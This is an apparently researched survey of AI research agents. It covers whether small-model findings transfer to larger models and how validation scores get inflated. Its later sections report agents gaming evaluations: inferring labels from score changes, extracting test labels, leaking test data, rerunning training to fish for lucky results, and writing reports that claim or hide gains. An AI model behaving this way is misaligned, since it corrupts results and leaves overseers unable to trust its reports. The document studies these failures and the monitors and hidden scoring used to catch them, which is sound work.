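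Models with 150 million parameters were relatively good proxies, picking the better option in about 80% of pairs. This corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.6 and, in the normal model of selection, a linear correlation of about 0.81. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run used only about 2% of the compute of a full-size run.

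Some of the remaining errors come from noise in the benchmarks. For some datasets, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds at the largest size was up to 2 points on most tasks.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of a method that fits a curve for each dataset to results from models of several sizes, then extrapolates. The simplest used a curve like the one above, with compute in place of *N*. None led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single size with the same compute. The example with X and Y suggests that this is because extrapolation depends on small differences between the floors, which small runs measure badly.

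The choice of score mattered more than the curve fitting. Small models predicted results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with very little compute, but needed far more for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Accuracy is a coarse score for a model that gets most answers wrong. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer, they could predict which dataset was better more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, with 0.01% of the target model's compute.

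### Tuning each candidate before comparing

Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate according to model size and kept it the same for all 25 datasets. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this usual practice answers the wrong question, because a company that adopts a dataset will then tune its training settings for that dataset. If $D_i$ is a dataset and $\lambda$ stands for the training settings, the dataset to look for is

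$$i^* = \operatorname{argmin}_i \; \min_{\lambda} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(D_i, \lambda).$$

A small change in learning rate can affect which dataset gives better results. In one experiment, a 125-million-parameter model was trained on two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The looser version gave better results at a common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

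A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate $\eta$, the step changes the validation loss by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx -\eta g + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 c,$$

where *g* measures how well the dataset's gradient points toward lower validation loss, and *c* measures how much the curvature of the loss penalizes large steps. Let dataset A have *g* = 1 and *c* = 8, and dataset B have *g* = 0.8 and *c* = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0079. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.06 and B by 0.07, so the order has reversed.

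Tuning every candidate separately, as Wen and colleagues did for optimizers, would remove the problem. But it takes many runs per candidate, and random variation between runs would still add noise to the comparison. As a shortcut, Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. Across 23 datasets, this raised Spearman's rho between the results of 125-million-parameter models and those of fully tuned 1-billion-parameter models to more than 0.95.

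The one-step example explains why rankings flip, but not why a tiny learning rate should give the right ranking. A wins at tiny rates, but if A and B each used its own best rate, B would win by 0.16 to 0.06. The support for the shortcut is the measured correlation and a proof for a simple class of models. The shortcut probably also works better for comparing datasets than for comparing the edits that agents make, because a tiny learning rate would hide most of the benefit of an edit that keeps training stable at high rates.

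Some settings need to change with model size, whichever candidate is being tested. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a log of training records for Karpathy's small open-source language models, describes one such setting, the batch size, which is the amount of text per weight update. Karpathy had tuned it to 0.5 million tokens on a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with 1 million. He then replaced the fixed value with a formula that calculates the batch size from the depth. An agent that tunes a setting on one small model finds a value only for that model, and someone has to work out how the value should scale.

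### ASI-Arch

In July 2025, ASI-Arch became one of the first agent systems to test its architectures at several sizes. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which was built to search for better forms of linear attention. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens. The baseline was DeltaNet, an existing linear-attention design.

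The agents wrote and trained thousands of small networks. They scored each one by averaging its improvement in loss, its improvement on benchmarks and a language model's rating of the design. The researchers then retrained some of the successful designs at larger sizes.

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Designs trained | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
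| Search | 20 million | 1 billion | 50 | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| First check | 340 million | 1 billion | 3 | about 150 | 105 |
| Final check | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 12 | 5 | 5 beat DeltaNet on average |

The five finalists scored 0.77 points higher than DeltaNet on average on the eight benchmarks that the search had used, but only 0.29 points higher on six new ones. Over all fourteen, the best finalist scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet, while Mamba2, a strong design by human researchers, scored 0.34 points higher than DeltaNet.

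The gain on new benchmarks is too small to be convincing. Scores on one of them, QA4MRE, move in steps of 0.83 points, which implies about 120 questions. One answer on that test therefore shifts a model's six-benchmark average by 0.14 points, half the reported gain.

The five finalists also trained more slowly, processing 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet in the researchers' own speed test. All models received the same number of tokens. With equal training time instead, DeltaNet could have been trained on 21% to 48% more text, which might have closed the gap.

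These results are weak evidence of how well the 20-million-parameter models ranked the designs. About three-quarters of all candidates beat DeltaNet in the search, which in the normal model puts it about 0.7 standard deviations below the average candidate. If it kept that position at larger sizes, even randomly chosen designs would usually beat it. At 340 million parameters, 70% of the retrained designs passed, although all of them had already passed once. The two stages used different criteria, so the two percentages can't be compared directly, but they give no sign of a strong correlation between performance at the two sizes. Xu and colleagues did not retrain a sample of the rejected designs, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

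ASI-Arch showed that some of its ideas work outside DeltaNet. It summarized what its best designs had in common as a set of rules, then applied them to three other types of model at 340 million parameters. The selected variants improved by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points, with the largest gain on GLA, the type most similar to DeltaNet.

### A search with three objectives

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test. The 16 agents all used GPT-6 Astra, but each had instructions based on a different scientific field. They trained 63 candidate architectures with about 150 million parameters and scored them on language modeling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval (finding a piece of information placed earlier in a text).

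The baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), was a recent design. All models received the same training compute, so a slower design trained on fewer tokens. The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), gives GDN2 a second memory that holds information relevant to every query. The researchers then trained 1.3-billion-parameter versions of CFDN and three baselines.

| Measure | GDN2, 150M | CFDN, 150M | GDN2, 1.3B | CFDN, 1.3B |
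|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA (lower is better) | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense reasoning, % | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Synthetic retrieval, % | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

At the larger size, CFDN beat all three baselines in every category, including realistic retrieval tasks that the search had not used. This is better evidence of transfer than ASI-Arch's, because the baselines were stronger and had equal compute.

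But the small models predicted the sizes of the gains badly. CFDN's perplexity on WikiText was 3.1% lower than GDN2's at 150 million parameters and 1.9% lower at 1.3 billion. Its lead in retrieval fell from 4.0 points to 0.4. In common-sense reasoning, it went from slightly behind to 1.9 points ahead. The order of the three baselines in that category, which was GDN2, GDN and KDA from best to worst at the small size, reversed at the large one. In synthetic retrieval their order stayed the same.

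Part of the retrieval gain disappeared before the models got larger. CFDN led by 21 points (50.0% to 28.9%) on the quick test that guided the search, but by 4 points on the full evaluation of the same small models, which required them to write out the answers. The two tests measure slightly different things, and the optimizer's curse inflates the lead on the quick test.

Liu and colleagues also ran a search that scored candidates only on language modeling. Its winner had a lower perplexity on LAMBADA (46.4) than CFDN (52.3) but did worse on everything else. Its common-sense accuracy, 42.25%, was even below that of the GDN2 baseline. Each condition had only one search, so chance may explain some of the difference. The result is still a warning for autoresearch, whose score also measures only language modeling.

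### Karpathy's two-day run

Reports about autoresearch often confuse the program Karpathy released with the version that produced his best-known result. The released program gives each experiment five minutes on one GPU. The other, described in nanochat's log as a private version, worked on a 12-layer nanochat model for about two days and tried roughly 700 changes. One copy of the released program could run only about 580 experiments in that time.

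The agent kept about 20 changes that lowered the validation loss. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog's account of Karpathy's post, the improvements added up when he combined them. Karpathy then applied them all to a 24-layer model. With the changes, eight H100 GPUs took 1.80 hours instead of 2.02, or 11% less time, to train the model to beat the average score of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on 22 tests.

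In the log, the launch command for the new record differed from the previous one only in stopping training after 8.7 tokens per parameter instead of 9.5. If the number of parameters stayed the same, the model needed about 8% less text and took about 3% less time to process each token. So most of the time saved came from learning more per token.

The new version's higher average is unlikely to be due to luck. Seven runs of the earlier version averaged 0.2571 on the 22 tests, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. Five runs of the new version averaged 0.2690 despite the shorter training. The difference is nearly four times its standard error.

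The result shows only that the 20 changes helped in combination. A few may have been useless or harmful on the larger model, with the others making up for them. The published figures don't include the time saved on the 12-layer model, so it is also unclear how much of the gain carried over to the larger one.

In a later comment on Hacker News, Karpathy said a second round had cut the time further, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. He had told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and this time the successful changes included new pieces of architecture as well as tuning.

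Another experiment with the same kind of training script tested longer runs instead of larger models. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had agents pursue nine goals, such as fewer parameters, less memory or faster responses, training each candidate for ten minutes. A new search then combined the discoveries into a program meant to minimize loss, and the researchers trained it for an hour.

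In Chen and colleagues' comparison, bits per byte on new text fell from 0.9295 to 0.9112 at nearly the same model size. Training loss was 0.131 lower than the reference program's with equal amounts of text and 0.073 lower with equal compute, so nearly half of the 0.131 reduction came from doing more computation per token. The ideas still helped in a run six times as long, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would help a larger model.

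### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

Anthropic has run two studies in which agents improved the training of other models to make them safer or easier to supervise. One, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), is about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The task was to judge which of two chat responses is better.

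The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student after training} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student's best possible result} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with perfect training data, a student that reaches 70% has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5. In the study, the teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion.

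Two researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum for their findings and a server that returned a PGR for each idea. The copies reached 0.97 for about $18,000 in computing costs.

The researchers gave each copy of the agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the copies all settled on similar ideas and achieved much less, though still almost three times the human score. A fixed workflow of planning and coding steps also hurt their progress.

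Anthropic then took the agents' two best methods to tasks they hadn't worked on.

| Test | Best method | Second-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Code | 0.47 | made results worse |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no significant gain | not tested |

The score of 0.47 on code was still twice the human baseline. But the best method made no statistically significant difference on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model with its own training infrastructure. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports the improvement as 0.5 points.

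Anthropic suggests that the trial may have been too limited, since it tested one idea with a simple scoring method. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also suspects that how the production model expresses its preferences played a role. More generally, Anthropic explains the result by the agents' tendency to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they work with. It recommends letting agents test their ideas on several datasets during the search.

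The production model was larger, but it also came from another model family and was trained with different software. The best method had already lost half its score on code before anyone applied it to a larger model. The failure seems at least as likely to have come from searching on a single chat dataset as from the difference in size.

The agents also cheated. On math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, without using the teacher. On code, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. The Decoder describes a third case, in which an agent worked out the correct labels by changing its answers and watching how the score changed. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, so they don't account for the 0.97.

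### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic published a second study that followed some of the company's own advice. Claude worked on ten kinds of unwanted behavior, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy, one at a time. Each had its own set of public benchmarks, usually three to five. Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, trained a model and tested the result. A method's score was the share of the safety gap it closed, where the gap is the distance between the model's original score and a perfect one.

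The rules blocked some easy ways to raise the score. A method didn't count if it harmed the model's general abilities, and Claude could not train the model to copy Claude's behavior. A monitoring agent read every proposed method before it was run.

Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behavior. For deception in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, it averaged 85% over several runs. In one run, it made more than 150 attempts and ended at 82%. Six experienced safety researchers working under the same rules closed 20% on average.

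The comparison of 85% with 20% overstates the agents' advantage, because the human participants had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their proposals. The figures are also averages, which don't show how the best entries compare. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method for deception performed 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead than the averages suggest.

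The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen during the search and in Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. They remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had used. Most were improved versions of published techniques. Of the proposals for reducing flattery, 98% involved training the model on its own non-flattering answers, which may help explain why they worked on other models.

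In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of its safety training. It tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

In this experiment, the agent searched on the large model itself, so nothing had to carry over from a smaller size. In the April study, agents found a method on small models, and Anthropic tried it on a large one without success. The new experiment shows that agents can improve a production model when they have the resources to test on it, but it does not show transfer between sizes. The evidence for transfer is the result on models up to 4.7 times larger.

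The findings are also limited because the early version had not yet had most of its safety training, which left a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and it checked only some general abilities.

Cheating was less of a problem than in April but did not disappear. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found cheating attempts in 39 (2.4%). Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could cheat by extracting test labels from a remote server and by reporting only its best results. Anthropic believes the monitor caught most cases because the model still tends to mention such plans in its reasoning, and warns that future models may not.

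### Comparing the cases

| Case | Increase in size | What the search measured | Kind of change | Baseline | Result on larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | 65 times | loss, benchmarks and a model's opinion | architecture | DeltaNet, same number of tokens | small gain, smaller on new benchmarks |
| CFDN | 9 times | three kinds of ability | architecture | three recent designs, same compute | ahead in every category |
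| Karpathy's two-day run | twice the layers | validation loss | training code and settings | Karpathy's own tuned code | 11% less training time |
| Anthropic, April | from 4 billion to a production model | one chat dataset | training method | production training | no significant gain |
| Anthropic, August | up to 4.7 times | several benchmarks per behavior | training data and methods | the untreated model | still effective |

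The increase in model size does not explain the results by itself. ASI-Arch's designs kept a small advantage when model size increased 65-fold. Claude Sonnet 4's size is not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the one failure involved a larger increase.

The breadth of the search fits the pattern better. The method that failed came from a search on one dataset, while the August methods and CFDN came from searches with several measures. Karpathy's run is an exception because it used a single measure. But his larger model had the same design and purpose as the small one, whereas the April method had to work on a different kind of model. A narrow search may be enough when only the model's size changes.

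Whether a change still helps in a larger model probably also depends on the kind of change. The agents' results alone don't show this, but in human-run research, larger models needed larger batches and benefited less from new optimizers. Karpathy's agent changed many settings of this sort, and the changes still helped at twice the depth, though they might not at ten times the depth.

The baselines also differed in strength. ASI-Arch's baseline, DeltaNet, was easy to beat, since most of the candidates did so. In the April study, the human score of 0.23 was also easy to beat, but the production training of Claude Sonnet 4 was presumably much harder to improve. Some of the apparent failure to transfer may be due to this difference in baselines.

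Five cases that differ in all of these respects can't separate the causes or provide a reliable failure rate. Even if they were a random sample, one failure in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. The sample probably isn't random, because researchers are more likely to publish a discovery that worked on a larger model.

All five cases also tested only the small-model winners at larger sizes. This shows whether a discovery still beats a baseline, but not whether the small models ranked the candidates correctly or how many better candidates were rejected. DataDecide was able to measure this for datasets because it trained every option at the largest size. A smaller version of that test would be feasible for agents. ASI-Arch retrained about 150 successful designs at 340 million parameters, and replacing 20 of them with randomly chosen rejects would have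 given a first estimate.

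## Noise, reuse and tampering in agents' validation scores

A research agent picks its winner by validation score, and the winner usually does worse on the test set than on the validation set, even when the model's size and training time stay the same. This can happen because some candidates score well by chance, because the agent adapts to a validation set it uses repeatedly, or because a candidate's code corrupts the score. In experiments so far, repeated use has hurt agents' results only a little, although theory gives good reason to worry about it. Inconsistent or corrupted scoring has done much more harm.

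### Three sources of false gains

Suppose an agent starts with a model that is 80% accurate and tries 50 edits, none of which changes its true accuracy. With 500 validation examples, measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If each edited model is scored on its own random validation split, the best of the 50 will seem about 4 points better than it is. This is called the optimizer's curse, and scoring the winner again on a new split would reveal it.

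Using the same split for every candidate makes comparisons more precise, because similar models get mostly the same examples right. Take two models with the same true accuracy *p*, and let *d* be the fraction of examples that only one of them gets right. With *n* validation examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \text{ on a shared split,} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} \text{ on separate splits.}$$

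With *p* = 0.8, *d* = 0.04 and *n* = 500, that is 0.9 points on a shared split and 2.5 on separate ones.

But a shared split also lets lucky gains accumulate. Suppose each edit corrects a random tenth of the model's wrong answers and makes just enough right ones wrong to keep true accuracy at 80%. The agent keeps an edit whenever validation accuracy rises. Since the examples never change, each lucky gain stays in the score, and later edits add to it. By a rough calculation, measured accuracy reaches about 87% after 50 edits. Scoring the final model again on the same split would still give 87%, and only a test on new examples would show that true accuracy is still about 80%.

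Finally, one of the edits might break the scoring code so that it reports 100%. That edit would get the top score, and neither repeated runs nor new examples would expose the problem if the same broken code computed the score.

### Self-reported and hidden scores

These errors can lower an agent's medal rate on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) report in *AIRA2* that choosing the final submissions of AIRA-dojo, a 2025 agent system, by test score instead of validation score would have raised its medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

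No real agent can choose submissions by test score, and the figure overstates what better validation could recover, because the best test score partly reflects luck on the test set. Among 20 equally good submissions, the best test score would be 1.9 standard deviations of test noise above the average, even though better validation could not improve the result.

AIRA2, the successor system, changes how agents get their scores. Before the search starts, the researchers divide the labeled data once and use the same division for every candidate.

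| Data | What the agent sees | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, 80% | examples and answers | training models |
| Search set, 10% | only the score | guiding the search |
| Selection set, 10% | nothing | choosing the final submission |
| Competition's test set | nothing | measuring the result |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues use a separate program to compute all the scores, a method they call hidden consistent evaluation. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which agents make their own data splits and calculate their own scores. They ran both versions on 30 competitions for 72 hours with eight GPUs. The results are percentile ranks on the human leaderboards, where 100 is first place.

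| Time | Self-reported scores | Hidden consistent evaluation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43.4 | 59.9 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 56.3 | 76.0 | 19.7 |

With self-reported scores, the agents stopped improving after the first day. With hidden evaluation they continued to improve. (The paper's text gives the differences as 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, which do not match its own table of results.)

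Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this kind of stagnation to inconsistent evaluation, whereas earlier work blamed overfitting to the validation data. They give two reasons. First, submissions chosen by search score kept improving on the test set as the search went on, when overfitting to the search set should have made them worse. Second, choosing submissions by their score on a selection set that the search hadn't used made only a marginal difference, and even choosing by test score would have added only about 4 points. They warn that overfitting may still appear when agents have more compute.

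This is good evidence that repeated use did little harm. It doesn't distinguish scores that were high by luck from corrupted ones, because the new system fixed the splits, hid the answers and took over the scoring at the same time.

Two details suggest that corrupted scores, or other large errors, caused much of the difference. The difference was already 16.5 points after three hours, before a long search had time to overfit. After 24 hours, the two versions won gold medals about equally often (32.2% with hidden evaluation and 30.7% without), but the version with hidden evaluation won medals of any kind more often (57.8% against 46.5%). So self-scoring agents seem to have done nearly as well in their good runs but had more bad ones. The standard errors are around 5 points, so chance could explain part of this pattern.

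### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Human researchers have also reused validation and test sets for years with less overfitting than theory suggests. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, cite a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public leaderboards. They suggest that successful strategies are usually short lists of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a learning rate, which can capture few quirks of a particular validation set.

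Researchers can test this explanation with agents, because a new agent knows nothing about an earlier agent's run except what its prompt contains. The experiment had four steps.

1. An explorer agent edited a training script in a loop like that of autoresearch and received a validation score after each attempt.
2. Each time it reached a new best score, a second agent read the logs and described the strategy in at most 32 tokens.
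3. A third agent, the reproducer, received only this description and the training data. It wrote its own script and trained a model.
4. The researchers compared the reproducer's validation score with the explorer's.

All the agents used Claude Opus. The eight tasks ranged from predicting incomes in census data to training image generators and language models. In 38 of 41 cases, the reproducer matched the explorer to within 5% or beat it. For one language model with about 30 non-default settings, a 16-token description was enough, but performance fell sharply at 8 tokens.

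The 5% margin is generous. If the explorer's accuracy is 94%, a reproducer passes with 89.5%. On two tasks, reproducers with no description would probably have passed. They averaged 79.2% on the census task, where the best agents reached about 82%, and 91.1% on sentiment in film reviews, where the best agents reached about 94%. These two tasks supplied 8 of the 41 cases. The test was harder on a task with synthetic gene-expression data, where reproducers without a description averaged 61.8% and the best agents reached about 75%.

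In a second experiment, the explorer learned after each submission only whether the new model was the best so far, which is one bit of information. On all eight tasks, it did as well as explorers that received the full score, or slightly better, so the exact score apparently added little. Autoresearch uses the same bit to decide whether to keep an edit, although its agent also sees the score.

### The description-length bound

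The mathematical argument starts with a list of possible descriptions $\mathcal{M}$, fixed before anyone looks at the validation set. Each description leads to one trained model. If every loss is between 0 and 1 and there are *n* validation examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

$$|\text{validation loss} - \text{true loss}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

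The proof starts with a single model chosen in advance, whose validation loss is off by more than ε with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For a list $\mathcal{M}$ of models, the probability that at least one is off by that much is at most $2|\mathcal{M}|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. Because the bound applies to every model on the list at once, it holds however the agent chose among them.

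Bertran and colleagues allow an explorer with one-bit feedback at most 50 submissions and stop it after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six fall somewhere among the remaining 49. There are 13,983,816 ways to place them. The researchers want 95% confidence for all seven improvements together, so each gets δ = 0.05/7. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound for the last one is

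$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 13{,}983{,}816 \times 7 / 0.05)}{10{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{22.09}{10{,}000}} = 0.047.$$

The model's true accuracy is therefore within 4.7 points of its validation accuracy. For the first submission, the bound is 2.4 points. A formula that is tighter for accuracies far from 50% roughly halves the 4.7-point bound on CIFAR-10. On the five classification tasks, validation accuracy differed from accuracy on unused data by at most 1.9 points.

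The same formula can compare agents with architecture searches. The next table assumes 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence.

| What the search can choose or learn from validation data | Possibilities | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one model chosen in advance) | 1 | 1.9 |
| An architecture in NAS-Bench-201 | 15,625 | 3.7 |
| One-bit feedback, seven improvements in 50 submissions | 14 million | 4.7 |
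| A pair of cells in the NASNet space | 10<sup>35</sup> | 9.2 |
| A 32-token description, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens | 10<sup>165</sup> | 20 |
| 50 exact accuracy scores | 10<sup>185</sup> | 21 |

If an architecture search trains its chosen architecture from scratch, the size of the search space provides a generalization guarantee, however long the search runs. There is almost no such guarantee for an agent that can write any code and sees exact scores. The bound for a 32-token description is also too weak to be useful, because it treats every string of tokens, including gibberish, as equally plausible. The reproduction experiment is therefore evidence that agents' strategies are simple, but the bound alone does not prove that they generalize.

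### Deliberate overfitting

If compression explains why agents rarely overfit, gains from overfitting should disappear when a strategy is compressed. Bertran and colleagues tested this by giving explorers direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximize validation performance by any means. On several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, so that memorization would raise validation scores more.

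The explorers responded by training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, validation performance was more than 10% better than performance on unused data. The researchers then gave 128-token descriptions to reproducers that had no access to the validation set. The reproducers fell short of the explorers' validation scores by more than 5% at all 38 checkpoints, and at 6 of the other 64.

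Failure to reproduce thus caught every case of overfitting in this test, but the test was designed to make overfitting extreme. A false gain of one or two points would not cross the 5% threshold. The share of correct alarms also depends on how common overfitting is. Here 37% of the checkpoints had overfitted, and 86% of the alarms were correct. If only 2% had overfitted, 18% of the alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

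A short description can also pass on a false gain. If a pretrained model has already seen the validation examples, the description can name it in only a few tokens, and the reproducer will get the same inflated score. Bertran and colleagues banned pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet because of this risk.

The bound covers only new examples from the same distribution, for models trained in the same way. It doesn't guarantee that a strategy will still work with longer training or a larger model. In the study's GPU experiments, every training run was limited to five to ten minutes, so the results on unused data don't show how well the strategies would work in longer runs.

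Compression limits selection noise but does not correct proxy bias, as the DARTS collapse shows. "Use skip connections everywhere" is a very short description, and any agent could reproduce the resulting network, but the network would still perform poorly.

### Overtuning

The evidence from classical hyperparameter optimization is less reassuring. According to Bertran and colleagues' summary, *Overtuning in hyperparameter optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalyzed large-scale experiments and found that overfitting through tuning is common and usually mild, but sometimes severe enough that the chosen settings generalize worse than the defaults.

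Hyperparameter searches can overfit even though a handful of hyperparameters is at least as easy to describe as an agent's strategy, so a short description isn't enough to prevent overfitting. The size of the validation set matters too. If a search compares 50 equally good models with 80% true accuracy and independent measurement errors, the highest validation score will probably be above 80%, and the gap will tend to be larger when the validation set is smaller.

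| Validation examples | Standard deviation of a score | Apparent lead of the best of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.8 points | 6.4 points |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

The classification tasks in the compression study had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples. With only 200 examples, the bound for choosing an architecture from NAS-Bench-201 would rise from 3.7 to 18 points. Research agents that work on small datasets, which are common in medicine, may therefore have the same problems as hyperparameter optimization even if their strategies are simple.

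Luck probably decides more comparisons late in a search because of range restriction, so overfitting could be common among the last few accepted edits even if its average rate is low.

### Code that corrupts its own score

In a conventional architecture search, a candidate is only a description that the evaluator takes as input, so it can benefit from the evaluator's biases but cannot change how the evaluator calculates the score.

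A research agent's candidate is a program. It may load the data, train the model and calculate the score, so a mistake in any of these steps can change the result.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an example from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, or whether they tied. The agent's code stored the correct outcomes as names but set the scoring function to look for numbers. The function found no matches and returned a perfect loss of 0.0, whatever the model predicted. Assigning equal probability to the three outcomes would normally give a loss of about 1.1.

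Nothing can beat a perfect score, so a greedy search would have kept this candidate forever. Rerunning it would have given 0.0 each time. A person who looked at the score would probably have been suspicious, but might not have noticed a similar bug that improved the loss by 3%. With AIRA2's external scoring, the same mistake would not affect the score that guides the search.

Agents also produce false scores on purpose. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In its tests of software skills, it detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. METR adds that prompts can influence the cheating rate.

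The agents in Anthropic's studies cheated too, so the problem is not limited to one developer's models or to software tests. A search that selects only on the score will keep any error that raises it, whether accidental or deliberate. The two kinds are likely to differ in frequency. Accidental errors can raise or lower a score, and many will crash the program. Deliberate changes are meant to raise it, and presumably become more likely as honest gains become harder to find.

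### Leakage

Hidden scoring doesn't help if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. Leakage is when information about the test answers reaches the model during development. When the validation and test sets come from the same public data, leakage raises both scores, so comparing them may not detect it.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks with published best results. The system beat the published result on 11 tasks, but when the researchers read all the solution code, they found problems in five of the 11.

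| Problem | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The solution used the test answers directly | 1 |
| The model trained on examples from the test set | 1 |
| A pretrained model had probably seen the test problems | 1 |
| A pretrained model was already specialized for nearly the same task | 2 |

The size of an improvement did not show whether it was genuine. The solution that used the test answers scored a perfect 1.0, 28% above the published best of 0.78. The six clean solutions beat the published results on their tasks by 6% to 29%. The tasks use different measures, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but a rule against large gains would have excluded some of the best clean solutions.

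The type of task was more informative. All five problems occurred in language or code tasks, where test sets are often public and pretrained models are easy to get. Only one of the six record-beating solutions to these tasks was clean. The other five clean solutions used models trained from scratch to predict properties of molecules or demand for shared rides.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues do not call the last two cases explicit leakage. They argue that those results reflect a good choice of model more than a new method. Human researchers also choose pretrained models that suit their task, and this may be fine if the aim is a useful classifier, but it does not show that an agent has discovered a better way to train one.

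A program searching for architectures on CIFAR-10 had no comparable opportunity, because it could not look for more data or swap in a model that someone else had trained.

### The written report as a proxy

People often judge an agent's research by reading its report, because repeating the experiments takes too long. The report becomes a proxy for the quality of the work. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) treats the evaluator as part of the research system and calls it "the component most exposed to gaming". A reader who accepts or rejects findings from a report is one such evaluator.

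Epoch AI, a research group, checked agents' reports against their results in an experiment called InnovationEval. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

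On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method made training much slower, and at similar training times it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its report claimed one.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both raised their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs to get a better result by chance. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own reruns out of its report.

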